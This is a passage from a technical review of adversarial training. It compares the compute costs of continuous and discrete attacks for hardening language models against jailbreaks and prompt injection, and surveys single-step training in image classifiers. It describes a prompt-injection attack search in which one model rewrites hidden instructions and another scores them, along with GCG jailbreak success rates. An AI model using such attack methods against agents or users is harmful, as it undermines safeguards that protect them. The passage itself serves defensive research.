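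Llama's higher ratio is partly due to its training settings. He et al. halved its batch to four examples during R2D2 training to stop its accuracy on clean reviews from collapsing. Each search then served half as many training examples, which doubled the search compute per example. The three models therefore don't show that the saving grows with model size.

He and colleagues also measured running time for continuous methods on an H200, with eight attack steps. CAT took 0.79 seconds per update on Pythia and 0.86 on Qwen. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a hidden layer instead of the input embeddings, took 0.65 seconds on both. By their FLOP formulas, LAT should need 5 to 7 percent more compute than CAT, but it finished 18 to 25 percent sooner. The timed portion of the code differed between methods, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Such FLOP estimates can distinguish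 a factor of 4 from a factor of 300, but they are too rough to rank methods that need similar amounts of compute. They did not time R2D2, so how its running time compares with CAT's is unknown for these classifiers.

### Training on rewritten text

Newer discrete attacks are also much faster than the version of GCG in HarmBench. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) put the fastest gradient-based ones at about one GPU-minute per sample, compared with HarmBench's 20 minutes. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads. They still judged gradient-based attacks too slow for training and instead chose a search in which one language model rewrites the injected text and another scores the results.

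For each training sample, the search runs for 30 rounds. In each round, the attacker model generates eight injections, the model in training responds to all of them, and the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The best injection goes into the next round, and the search tries 240 injections in total. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way took 18 hours on 16 H200s, or 288 GPU-hours.

The 288 GPU-hours are only slightly less than gradient-based attacks would have needed. At one GPU-minute each, attacking all 19,157 training samples once would take 319 GPU-hours, not counting weight updates. The 288 GPU-hours also exclude the attacker and the judge, which were Gemini models that Chen and colleagues called over the internet. The judge alone had to score about 4.6 million responses. The rewriting search has other advantages: it can handle many samples at once on existing infrastructure, and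 it produces readable injections, whereas gradient-based suffixes look like gibberish and are easy to filter out.

Chen and colleagues also tried the embedding attack, which was faster, but they did not find it effective. Results on jailbreaks may therefore not carry over to prompt injection.

Reusing finished attacks saved much more compute. Chen and colleagues stored the injections from the Llama run and trained Qwen3.6-27B on them in 7 hours on 8 H200s, or 56 GPU-hours. This was a fifth of the original figure, for a model more than three times as large. However, reuse may reduce robustness somewhat, as Dékány and colleagues found when they trained MixAT on attacks computed in advance against the original model.

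### Comparisons at equal robustness

He and colleagues' results for Qwen and Pythia come closest to a comparison at equal robustness. GCG succeeded as often against models trained with R2D2 as against those trained with CAT, but R2D2 took four to five times as many FLOPs per training example as CAT.

The match is only approximate. He and colleagues attacked 100 reviews per model, so a real difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Their test attack was also weak. It used ten GCG steps of 128 candidates, or about 1,300 passes, compared with 257,000 for a full attack. The figures also measure compute per example, and the two methods may have trained on different numbers of examples.

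On Llama, CAT used less compute than R2D2 and was far more robust, so the factor of 20 understates its advantage in that experiment. But He and colleagues trained R2D2 for only five rounds there because of their compute budget, and they expect that more rounds could improve it.

The match on film reviews may not hold on other tasks. He and colleagues tested Pythia on password checking, where the inputs are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix is a large change. GCG succeeded in 4 percent of cases after R2D2 and in 88 percent after LAT. They don't report results for CAT on this task, but the LAT result shows that a continuous method can save compute and lose most of the protection.

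The match is looser for the chat models that Dékány and colleagues tested. For 77.5 percent of requests, at least one of their attacks succeeded against R2D2, compared with 67.5 percent for the CAT model they trained, although the two models were vulnerable to different attacks.

| Study | Unit | Baseline | Compared with | Baseline's cost as a multiple | What is held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
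| Xhonneux and colleagues | Seconds per weight update | R2D2 | CAT, CAPO | 490 | Model and processor, but not batch size or robustness |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | GPU-hours per run, calculated from one update | R2D2 | CAT | 1,256 | Model and processor, but not batch size, updates or robustness |
| Dékány and colleagues | GPU-hours per run | R2D2 | CAT | 9.6 | Model size and type of processor; overall robustness only roughly |
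| Dékány and colleagues | Hours per run | MixAT with GCG | MixAT | 7.7 to 8.1 | Model, processor and updates, but not robustness |
| Dékány and colleagues | Hours per run | MixAT | PAP-AT | 1.2 to 1.75 | Model, processor and updates, but not robustness |
| He and colleagues | FLOPs per 512-token example | R2D2 | CAT, on Qwen and Pythia | 4.4 and 5.0 | Model, task and success rate of a short GCG attack |
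| He and colleagues | FLOPs per 512-token example | R2D2 | CAT, on Llama | 20.3 | Model and task, but not robustness |
| Chen and colleagues | GPU-hours | One gradient-based attack per sample, estimated, without training | Rewriting search with training, without attacker and judge | 1.1 | Number of samples, but not robustness |

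## What theory says extra attack steps can add

Cutting the inner attack from ten steps to one saves compute but may weaken the attack. How much it weakens depends on how strongly the loss curves inside the ball and whether the steps are long enough to reach the edge.

### When one step is enough

Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the quantity the attack tries to raise, and let $g$ be its gradient at $\delta=0$. If $\ell$ is linear inside the ball, then $\ell(\delta)=\ell(0)+g\cdot\delta$, and the best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ points straight along the gradient:

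$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad \ell(\delta^*)-\ell(0)=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert.$$

A single step of length $\varepsilon$ therefore lands on the maximum.

Now let the loss curve, but suppose the gradient changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. At distance $t$ from the start, the linear estimate has the slope wrong by at most $Ht$. Adding up these errors from 0 to $\varepsilon$ gives

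$$\big|\,\ell(\delta)-\ell(0)-g\cdot\delta\,\big|\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}H\varepsilon^2 .$$

One step therefore gains at least $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert-H\varepsilon^2/2$, and no perturbation in the ball gains more than $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert+H\varepsilon^2/2$. So all further steps together can add at most $H\varepsilon^2$, which is a fraction $H\varepsilon/\lVert g\rVert$ of the linear gain $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$.

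If this ratio is 0.01, nine more steps can add about 1 percent. If it is close to 1, the gradient at the end of the first step may differ from $g$ by nearly the length of $g$ and may point in a very different direction. Recomputing the gradient is then worth the extra passes. A large $H$ doesn't prove that more steps help, though, because $H$ describes the sharpest curvature anywhere in the ball, and the attack may never encounter that curvature.

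Longer prompts make one step less reliable. Each of the $n$ tokens has its own ball, so the perturbation of the whole prompt can be $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ long. If the gradient is spread evenly over the tokens, the ratio to check becomes $H\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/\lVert g\rVert$. For a prompt of 100 tokens, one step is then reliable only up to a tenth of the curvature allowed for a single token. Applying this test to CAT would require gradient lengths and curvatures around real prompts, which Xhonneux and colleagues don't report.

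CAT's attack also loses a little strength because it moves by the sign of the gradient but projects onto a Euclidean ball, and the sign vector generally doesn't point along the gradient. For a token whose gradient entries roughly follow a bell curve, a sign step projected back to the ball's surface achieves about 80 percent of the best linear gain. Extra steps can't recover the rest when the loss is linear, because every later step moves in the same direction and ends at the same point.

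### A worked example

Take a perturbation with two coordinates, a radius of 1, and the loss

$$\ell(\delta)=2\delta_1+\delta_2-2\delta_1^2 .$$

The gradient at the start is $(2,1)$, with length 2.24. It changes by 4 per unit of distance along $\delta_1$, so $H\varepsilon=4$, well above 2.24. The table compares one full-length step with three steps of length 0.5, where each step follows the gradient at its starting point.

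| Attack | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step of length 1 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.64 |
| First step of length 0.5 | (0.45, 0.22) | 0.72 |
| Second step | (0.55, 0.71) | 1.21 |
| Third step, after projection | (0.35, 0.94) | 1.39 |
| True maximum | (0.39, 0.92) | 1.40 |

The full-length step achieves less than half of the available increase, although the linear estimate was 2.24. It goes too far along $\delta_1$, where the loss peaks at 0.5 and then falls. The first short step alone produces a larger increase. The next two steps use recomputed gradients, which point more towards $\delta_2$, and bring the attack within 1 percent of the maximum.

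If the radius shrinks to 0.1, $H\varepsilon$ falls to 0.4, and one full-length step reaches 99.7 percent of the maximum on the same loss. The number of steps an attack needs therefore depends on both the radius and the model. It can also change during training, because each weight update changes the loss. This happens in catastrophic overfitting, a failure in image classifiers where the loss stops being nearly linear inside the ball while the attack still takes a single step.

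### The gradient at the worst case

A weak attack matters because it changes the gradient that updates the weights. When the weights change, the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ moves too, so one might expect the training gradient to need a correction for that movement. By Danskin's theorem, it needs none:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y).$$

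The gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed by finding the exact worst case $\delta^*$, treating it as a constant, and taking the ordinary gradient. This works because no small allowed move away from a maximum raises the loss to first order, so a slight shift of $\delta^*$ has no first-order effect.

The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, and it also needs a unique worst case to give a single gradient. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, note that networks with common components such as ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks, do not strictly meet its conditions. In CAT, even an exact attack would give the right gradient only for the away loss, because the toward loss can have a different worst case.

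If the attack stops before reaching the worst-case perturbation, training applies the correct gradient formula to a weaker perturbation. The error depends on how far that perturbation is from the worst case and how quickly the weight gradient changes as the input moves.

### Measuring an unfinished attack

In place of the unknown distance to the true maximum, Wang and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the current gradient, the first-order stationary condition. For an attack at $\delta$ that may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, it is

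$$c(\delta)=\max_{\lVert\delta'\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot\nabla\ell(\delta)=\varepsilon\lVert\nabla\ell(\delta)\rVert_1-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(\delta).$$

The quantity $c$ is the further gain that a linear estimate from the current point predicts. It is zero if the gradient vanishes or if the attack has already gone as far as it can in the direction the gradient indicates. For a Euclidean ball, the formula uses the gradient's Euclidean length instead of the sum of absolute values. In the example above, $c$ is 2.24 at the start, 2.83 after the full-length step, and 0.02 after three short steps.

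A value of zero means only that no small move improves the attack to first order. This is also true at a poor local maximum, so the attack may not have found the worst case.

Wang and colleagues use $c$ to bound what a sloppy attack does to training. If every inner attack ends with $c\le\tau$, then over $T$ weight updates

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\rVert^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\tau}{\mu}.$$

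The left side is the average squared length of the true training gradient, which approaches zero if training converges. The first term on the right depends on the noise of the updates ($\sigma$), the smoothness of the problem ($L$) and the initial excess loss ($\Delta$), and shrinks as training goes on. The second term does not shrink with training, and it is larger when the tolerance $\tau$ is larger or when the weight gradient changes faster with the input ($L_{\theta x}$). Under this bound, more weight updates cannot make up for an inner attack that always stops early.

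The bound is of limited use for single-step training because it depends on the constant $\mu$. It assumes that the loss curves downwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ everywhere in the ball, which rules out several local maxima. For a nearly linear loss, $\mu$ approaches zero and the bound grows to infinity, even though a single step is then almost perfect. The result is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a larger $\tau$ produces a worse model.

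### Early and late in training

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the attack's precision matters mostly late in training. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, with a radius of 8/255. With 20 attack steps, step sizes of $\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/4$ gave the most robust models, and the attacks in those runs ended with $c$ closer to zero. The losses on attacked images were almost the same for every step size, so two runs can have similar training losses even when their models differ in robustness.

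Raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 at a fixed step size of $\varepsilon/6$ made little difference. Twelve steps of this size can cross the ball from any starting point, and Wang and colleagues found little or no gain once the attack could cross it.

Attacks converged easily in the tenth of 120 epochs (passes through the training data), but less well by epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues then replaced the attack in the first 20 epochs with a single full-length step. The final model became more robust, and the share of late attacks with $c$ below 0.1 rose from under 30 to over 35 percent. They suggest that very hard examples at the start may stop a network from learning useful features.

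They used this to design a schedule that sets a loose target for $c$ at first, tightens it to zero by epoch 100, and stops each attack once it meets the current target. Against a 20-step attack, accuracy rose from 40.0 to 42.4 percent on the small network and from 45.8 to 48.7 percent on a much wider one. Against a different attack that they considered the strongest, the wider network gained only half a percentage point.

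These results support using few steps early and more later, at least for classifiers that start from random weights. CAT starts from a trained chat model and makes at most five passes through its data. It may have no comparable early phase, because the model has already learned its features when adversarial training begins.

### Whether ten steps can cross the ball

An attack of $K$ steps cannot travel further than $K$ times the length of one step. With sign steps, that length isn't $\alpha$. Each of the $d$ coordinates moves by $\alpha$, so the step has length

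$$\sqrt{d\,\alpha^2}=\alpha\sqrt d .$$

Gemma's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, and Xhonneux and colleagues list a step size of 0.001, so one step has length 0.045. Ten steps cover at most 0.45 per token, and only if they all point the same way. Ten steps in unrelated directions would typically end about 0.14 from the start.

The table applies the same calculation to the listed CAT settings.

| Model | Step size $\alpha$ | Dimensions $d$ | Reach of ten steps | Listed $\varepsilon$ | Reach divided by $\varepsilon$ |
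|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.001 | 2,048 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.001 | 3,072 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Mistral, Llama 2 | 0.0001 | 4,096 | 0.064 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Zephyr | 0.0001 | 4,096 | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.85 |

If the listed $\varepsilon$ is the actual radius, ten steps can reach the surface for every model except Zephyr, where they cover at most 85 percent of the distance. But Xhonneux and colleagues scale $\varepsilon$ to the mean embedding length $m$, which would make the radius $\varepsilon m$. The paper gives neither the values of $m$ nor a rule for scaling $\alpha$. If the code scales only $\varepsilon$, the last column gives the largest $m$ at which ten steps can reach the surface. For Gemma this limit is 1.5. A mean length of 3 would make the radius 0.9, and the attack could cover only half of it. With the main text's $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, Gemma's limit would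 be 4.5. If the code also scales $\alpha$ by $m$, $m$ cancels and only Zephyr's attack falls short.

If an attack cannot reach the surface of the ball, the model in effect trains against a smaller ball, of radius $K\alpha\sqrt d$. Adding steps then enlarges that ball, so any gain in robustness may come from larger perturbations rather than a better search among perturbations of the same size. Cutting the number of steps can also enlarge the perturbations if each step is made longer. In their one-step variant of CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the radius of the ball. For Gemma, a sign step with that $\alpha$ is about 45 times as long as the radius, so the projection always pulls it back to the surface, which can be further out than ten short steps would reach.

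Reach also affects how to interpret a positive stationary value $c$. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of an adversarial training method for image classifiers, proves for one-dimensional inputs that if the steps are long enough in total to cross the radius and $c$ is still positive, the gradient must have changed sign during the attack. This suggests a rugged loss. If the steps are too short in total to cross the radius, a positive $c$ may mean only that the attack ran out of steps.

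### A theory of continuous adversarial training

None of these arguments explains why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks that use real text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a result on that question for a much simpler model.

Fu and Wang study a linear transformer, which has one attention layer and no softmax, the nonlinear function that normally sets the attention weights. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of an unknown linear function, followed by a query $x_q$ whose answer the model must predict. This is in-context learning, because the model works out the function from the prompt without changing its weights. Fu and Wang add a trainable embedding matrix $W^E$, and training perturbs each example's embedding $W^Ex_i$ within a radius $\varepsilon$.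 The test attack, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix, instead perturbs the original inputs of only the last $M$ examples, each by up to $\rho$.

Their main theorem bounds the average squared error of the trained model under the test attack:

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions) and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger $\varepsilon$ in training lowers the bound on error under an attack on the inputs. Fu and Wang take this as the explanation of why continuous adversarial training works on jailbreaks.

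The constant term in the bound weakens the theorem's support for that claim. In the proof, this term is the average squared size of the correct answers. A model that always predicts zero has an error of half that amount, as Fu and Wang define error. By their formula for the trained model, predictions shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows with the embedding matrix held fixed. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a model that resists the attack from one that ignores its prompt.

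The theorem also leaves the number of attack steps open. Fu and Wang begin with the exact maximum over the ball, which is already stronger than anything a $K$-step attack guarantees. Because that maximum is hard to handle, they replace it with a formula that is always at least as large, and they analyse a model trained on the formula. The three losses stand in a fixed order:

$$\text{loss found by } K \text{ steps}\;\le\;\text{exact worst case}\;\le\;\text{loss in the theorem}.$$

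A developer minimises the first, but the theorem concerns the last. Neither $K$ nor $\alpha$ appears in the bound, so it doesn't favour either one attack step or ten.

Fu and Wang also kept the number of steps fixed in their experiments on real language models. They used ten steps of length 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.05, and scaled each token's gradient to unit length instead of taking signs. Five steps in a straight line reach the ball's surface, which leaves five to correct the direction. They tested a penalty on uneven singular values, based on the theorem. Averaged over five responses per prompt, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 23.6 percent with CAT to 15.6 percent with the penalty. On Vicuna it rose from 12.6 to 16.4 percent, while the quality of ordinary answers improved. They also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, so the penalty alone may not explain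 either change.

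## Single-step and free adversarial training in vision

Since at least 2017, researchers have been testing how few attack steps are needed to train robust image classifiers. They found that one step can be enough at a small radius, but at a larger radius it can leave a model with no resistance to stronger attacks. They measure robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack has altered them.

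### The multi-step standard

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a seven-step inner attack. The radius was 8/255, so the attack could change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 8. The network labelled 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 56.1 percent against a single-step attack, 50.0 percent against seven steps and 45.8 percent against 20. Even though the network had real resistance, the single-step test overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points compared with the 20-step test.

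Training an image classifier with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a seven-step run takes about four days on a single graphics processor. For ImageNet, a dataset of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it cites a group that used 128 processors and a 30-step attack, which required 31 times the compute of ordinary training.

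Mądry and colleagues had also tried training on the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the attack that takes one full-length step. At a large radius, the networks learned to classify FGSM images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. At a smaller radius, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

### Free adversarial training

The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also produce gradients for the input image, at almost no extra cost. Ordinary adversarial training uses only one of the two at a time. Shafahi and colleagues use both, by training on the same batch of images $m$ times in a row:

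1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to the batch. At the very start of training, $\delta$ is zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the images.
3. Update the weights with the first set of gradients.
4. Move $\delta$ by $\varepsilon$ in the sign direction of the second set, and clip it to the allowed range.
5. Repeat with the same images until the batch has had $m$ turns, then load the next batch and keep $\delta$ as its starting point.

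Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, which is why the method is called "free". However, each perturbation is slightly out of date because step 4 uses gradients from before the weight update, and the first turn of each new batch uses a perturbation computed for different images.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the results were as follows.

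| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Seven attack steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With eight replays, free training matched the seven-step model in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, free training reached 25.9 percent robust accuracy, compared with 22.8 percent for seven-step training.

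Free training matched ordinary adversarial training less closely on ImageNet. At radius 2/255, free training with $m=4$ reached 43.4 percent accuracy against a 100-step attack, after less than 50 hours on four processors. At radius 4/255 it reached 31.8 percent, while ordinary adversarial training with two attack steps reached 36.3 percent but took about three and a half times as long. Using a much deeper network for free training narrowed the gap to 0.3 points but made free training take 2.4 times as long, which reduces the speedup at roughly equal robustness to a factor of about 1.4.

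### One step from a random start

Free training worked even though each of its updates to $\delta$ is a full-length FGSM step, the attack that had failed in earlier experiments. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that it worked because each batch starts from the perturbation left by the previous one instead of from zero. So they returned to single-step adversarial training, but drew the starting perturbation at random from the whole allowed range. The attack then takes one step of length $\alpha$ and clips the result to that range.

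They tested the trained CIFAR-10 models with a 50-step attack, repeated from ten random starting points. The free and seven-step runs in this table use the same faster training recipe as the single-step runs.

| Inner attack | Step size | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
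| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 8/255 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| Seven steps | | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training from a random start is as effective as training with PGD. Their results support this when compared with the 45.8 percent robust accuracy that Mądry's group had published for a different network under a weaker test attack. However, their best single-step model scores 4.6 points lower than the model from their own seven-step PGD run.

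Their timings are also a good test of how much extra compute "free" training needs. They looked for the fewest epochs in which each method reaches 45 percent robust accuracy.

| Method | Epochs needed | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Seven steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

Time per epoch follows the $K+1$ rule almost exactly. A free epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one, a single-step epoch takes 1.9 times as long, and a seven-step epoch takes 8.0 times as long. But free training needs eight times as many epochs as seven-step training, so the two take about the same total time. Most of the sevenfold saving that Shafahi's group reported disappears when both methods use a well-tuned learning-rate schedule.

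*Fast is better than free* reports a single-step training run of 6 minutes, compared with 80 hours for the original seven-step run. Most of the speedup comes from a smaller network, a shorter schedule and half-precision arithmetic, which together cut the seven-step run from 4,966 minutes to 17.5, a factor of 284. Switching to one step made training a further 2.8 times faster. On ImageNet at radius 2/255, single-step training took 12 hours and reached 43.4 percent robust accuracy, while free training took 52 hours and reached 43.3 percent. Half precision alone would have cut free training to 39 hours.

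The 50-step attack may have missed perturbations that work, so Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on two small networks trained on handwritten digits. The solver either finds a perturbation that fools the network or proves that none exists. At radius 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, it verified 96.8 percent of images for the network trained with a single-step attack and 96.7 percent for the one trained with a 40-step attack. Single-step training can give real robustness, at least on an easy task. Exact verification is too slow for larger networks, or even for the same networks at radius 0.3.

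### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table of single-step runs are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The model becomes steadily more robust for most of the run, then loses all of that robustness within an epoch or two.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at radius 8/255, using one FGSM step starting from zero perturbation. The collapse came around epoch 23.

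| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the single-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the loss under PGD was never more than 5 percent above the loss under FGSM, so a single step solved the inner problem almost perfectly. Afterward, the single FGSM step hardly attacked the model. The accuracy of 86.7 percent is about what such models achieve on unaltered images.

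During the collapse, the loss on attacked images drops sharply, so a developer who watches only the training loss could mistake it for a breakthrough. A slightly stronger attack is enough to detect it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when robust accuracy fell suddenly. With this check, the run that started from zero ended with a robust accuracy of 38.9 percent instead of 0. Because training stopped early, accuracy on unaltered images was 71.1 percent instead of 85.2.

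A collapsed model can learn to infer the correct label from the FGSM perturbation, because FGSM uses that label to compute the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues had already noticed this effect, called label leaking, in their FGSM runs. It works only for the perturbations that FGSM produces. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed model with PGD, the perturbations tended to lie between zero and the edge of the allowed range, while on a healthy model they tended to lie near the edge. The loss of a collapsed model has a sharp peak partway along the FGSM direction, and a full-length step goes past it.

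Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually over a long training run. It also affects multi-step training.

### Radius, step size and local linearity

Catastrophic overfitting is not a problem at small radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost no difference between methods up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, or up to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Beyond those radii, single-step training from a zero perturbation collapsed. A random start extended the safe range on CIFAR-10 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, but at larger radii.

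Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it produces more varied perturbations. FGSM from zero moves every colour value by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down, so the network never sees smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by running a ten-step attack and then pushing every coordinate of the result to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which removed the variety but kept the ten-step search. Training on these perturbations gave a robust accuracy of 50.6 percent, against 50.5 percent for the ordinary ten-step attack, so variety does not explain why a random start helps.

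Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For an image with $d$ colour values, they prove that the average length after the random start, the step and the clipping is at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}\,.$$

An FGSM perturbation started from zero has length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. With the recommended $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$, the formula gives $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and this value rises with the step size until it equals the FGSM length at $\alpha=2\varepsilon$. The random start stopped working well before that point. At radius 8/255, Wong and colleagues got zero robust accuracy with steps longer than 11/255, or about $1.4\varepsilon$. On this account, the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, which keeps it in the region where the linear estimate is accurate.

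This explanation predicts that a shorter step from zero should do as well as a random start, and it did. In runs with early stopping at radius 8/255, robust accuracy was 45.4 percent with a step of 7/255 from zero, 45.6 percent with the random start, and 36.4 percent with the full step. The drawback is that using shorter perturbations in effect trains the model against a smaller ball.

To follow linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

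$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is random noise within the radius. The value is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. An untrained network starts at about 0.85, which explains why single-step training goes well at first. For a very wide one-layer network they also prove that random initial weights give at least 0.5 on average. Training itself then destroys the linearity.

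This can also happen in a shallow network. They trained a network with a single layer of four small filters at radius 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and had grown much larger than the rest. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no single filter responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

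### Remedies

If lost linearity causes the collapse, penalising it should prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds the penalty $\lambda\,(1-\text{gradient alignment})$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets its weight. With GradAlign, single-step training didn't collapse at any radius they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Minimising the penalty requires computing gradients of gradients, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

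| Inner attack on CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One step from zero | 0.02% |
| One step, random start | 45.1% |
| Free, $m=8$ | 45.9% |
| One step with GradAlign | 47.6% |
| Two steps | 48.4% |
| Ten steps | 50.5% |

At this radius, GradAlign takes about six times as long as training without an attack, while training with two plain attack steps takes about three times as long and gives a slightly more robust model. GradAlign becomes useful at larger radii such as 16/255, where two-step training also collapses. Early stopping is a weaker substitute for GradAlign at those radii. With it, the random-start method reached 22.2 percent, compared with 30.7 percent for ten-step training.

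*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) proposed N-FGSM, a remedy that takes less compute. Training adds uniform random noise of up to $k=2\varepsilon$ to each colour value, then takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image. It does not clip the result back to the radius, because clipping would remove part of the FGSM step and leave something closer to plain noise. N-FGSM avoided collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and it matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time. A few of the largest radii required more noise or a shorter step.

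This result does not fit easily with the account based on length. If the noise and the step are unrelated, an N-FGSM perturbation is about $\sqrt{7/3}\approx1.5$ times as long as an FGSM one, but it prevents the collapse. Lengthening the FGSM step without noise still gave zero robust accuracy, so length alone doesn't help. The outcome depends on the balance between noise and step size. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7 percent robust accuracy and a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero.

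This fits the local-linearity account better than the idea that perturbations must be short. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface looked as undistorted after N-FGSM as after GradAlign. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), which derives a similar method by simplifying GradAlign, also attributes the benefit of noise to better local linearity, not to the noisy images serving as extra training data.

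De Jorge and colleagues report that ten-step training remains more robust than N-FGSM or GradAlign, and that the gap grows with the radius. They describe ten-step training as using ten times as much compute as N-FGSM, which is right for the attack. For the whole training run, the $K+1$ rule gives 11 for ten-step training and 2 for N-FGSM, a factor of 5.5.

It is hard to predict when a collapse will happen. On ImageNet at radius 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random-start method collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same radius, with plain FGSM falling to 0.08 percent robust accuracy while the random-start method kept 16.5 percent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain the disagreement.

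### The question in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat catastrophic overfitting as an open problem, and most look for its cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies training images for which the single-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few such images appear before the collapse, while robust accuracy still looks normal. The paper proposes a penalty that discourages these failed attacks and reports negligible extra compute. The failures are consistent with a step that overshoots a peak in the loss, and they could serve as an early warning.

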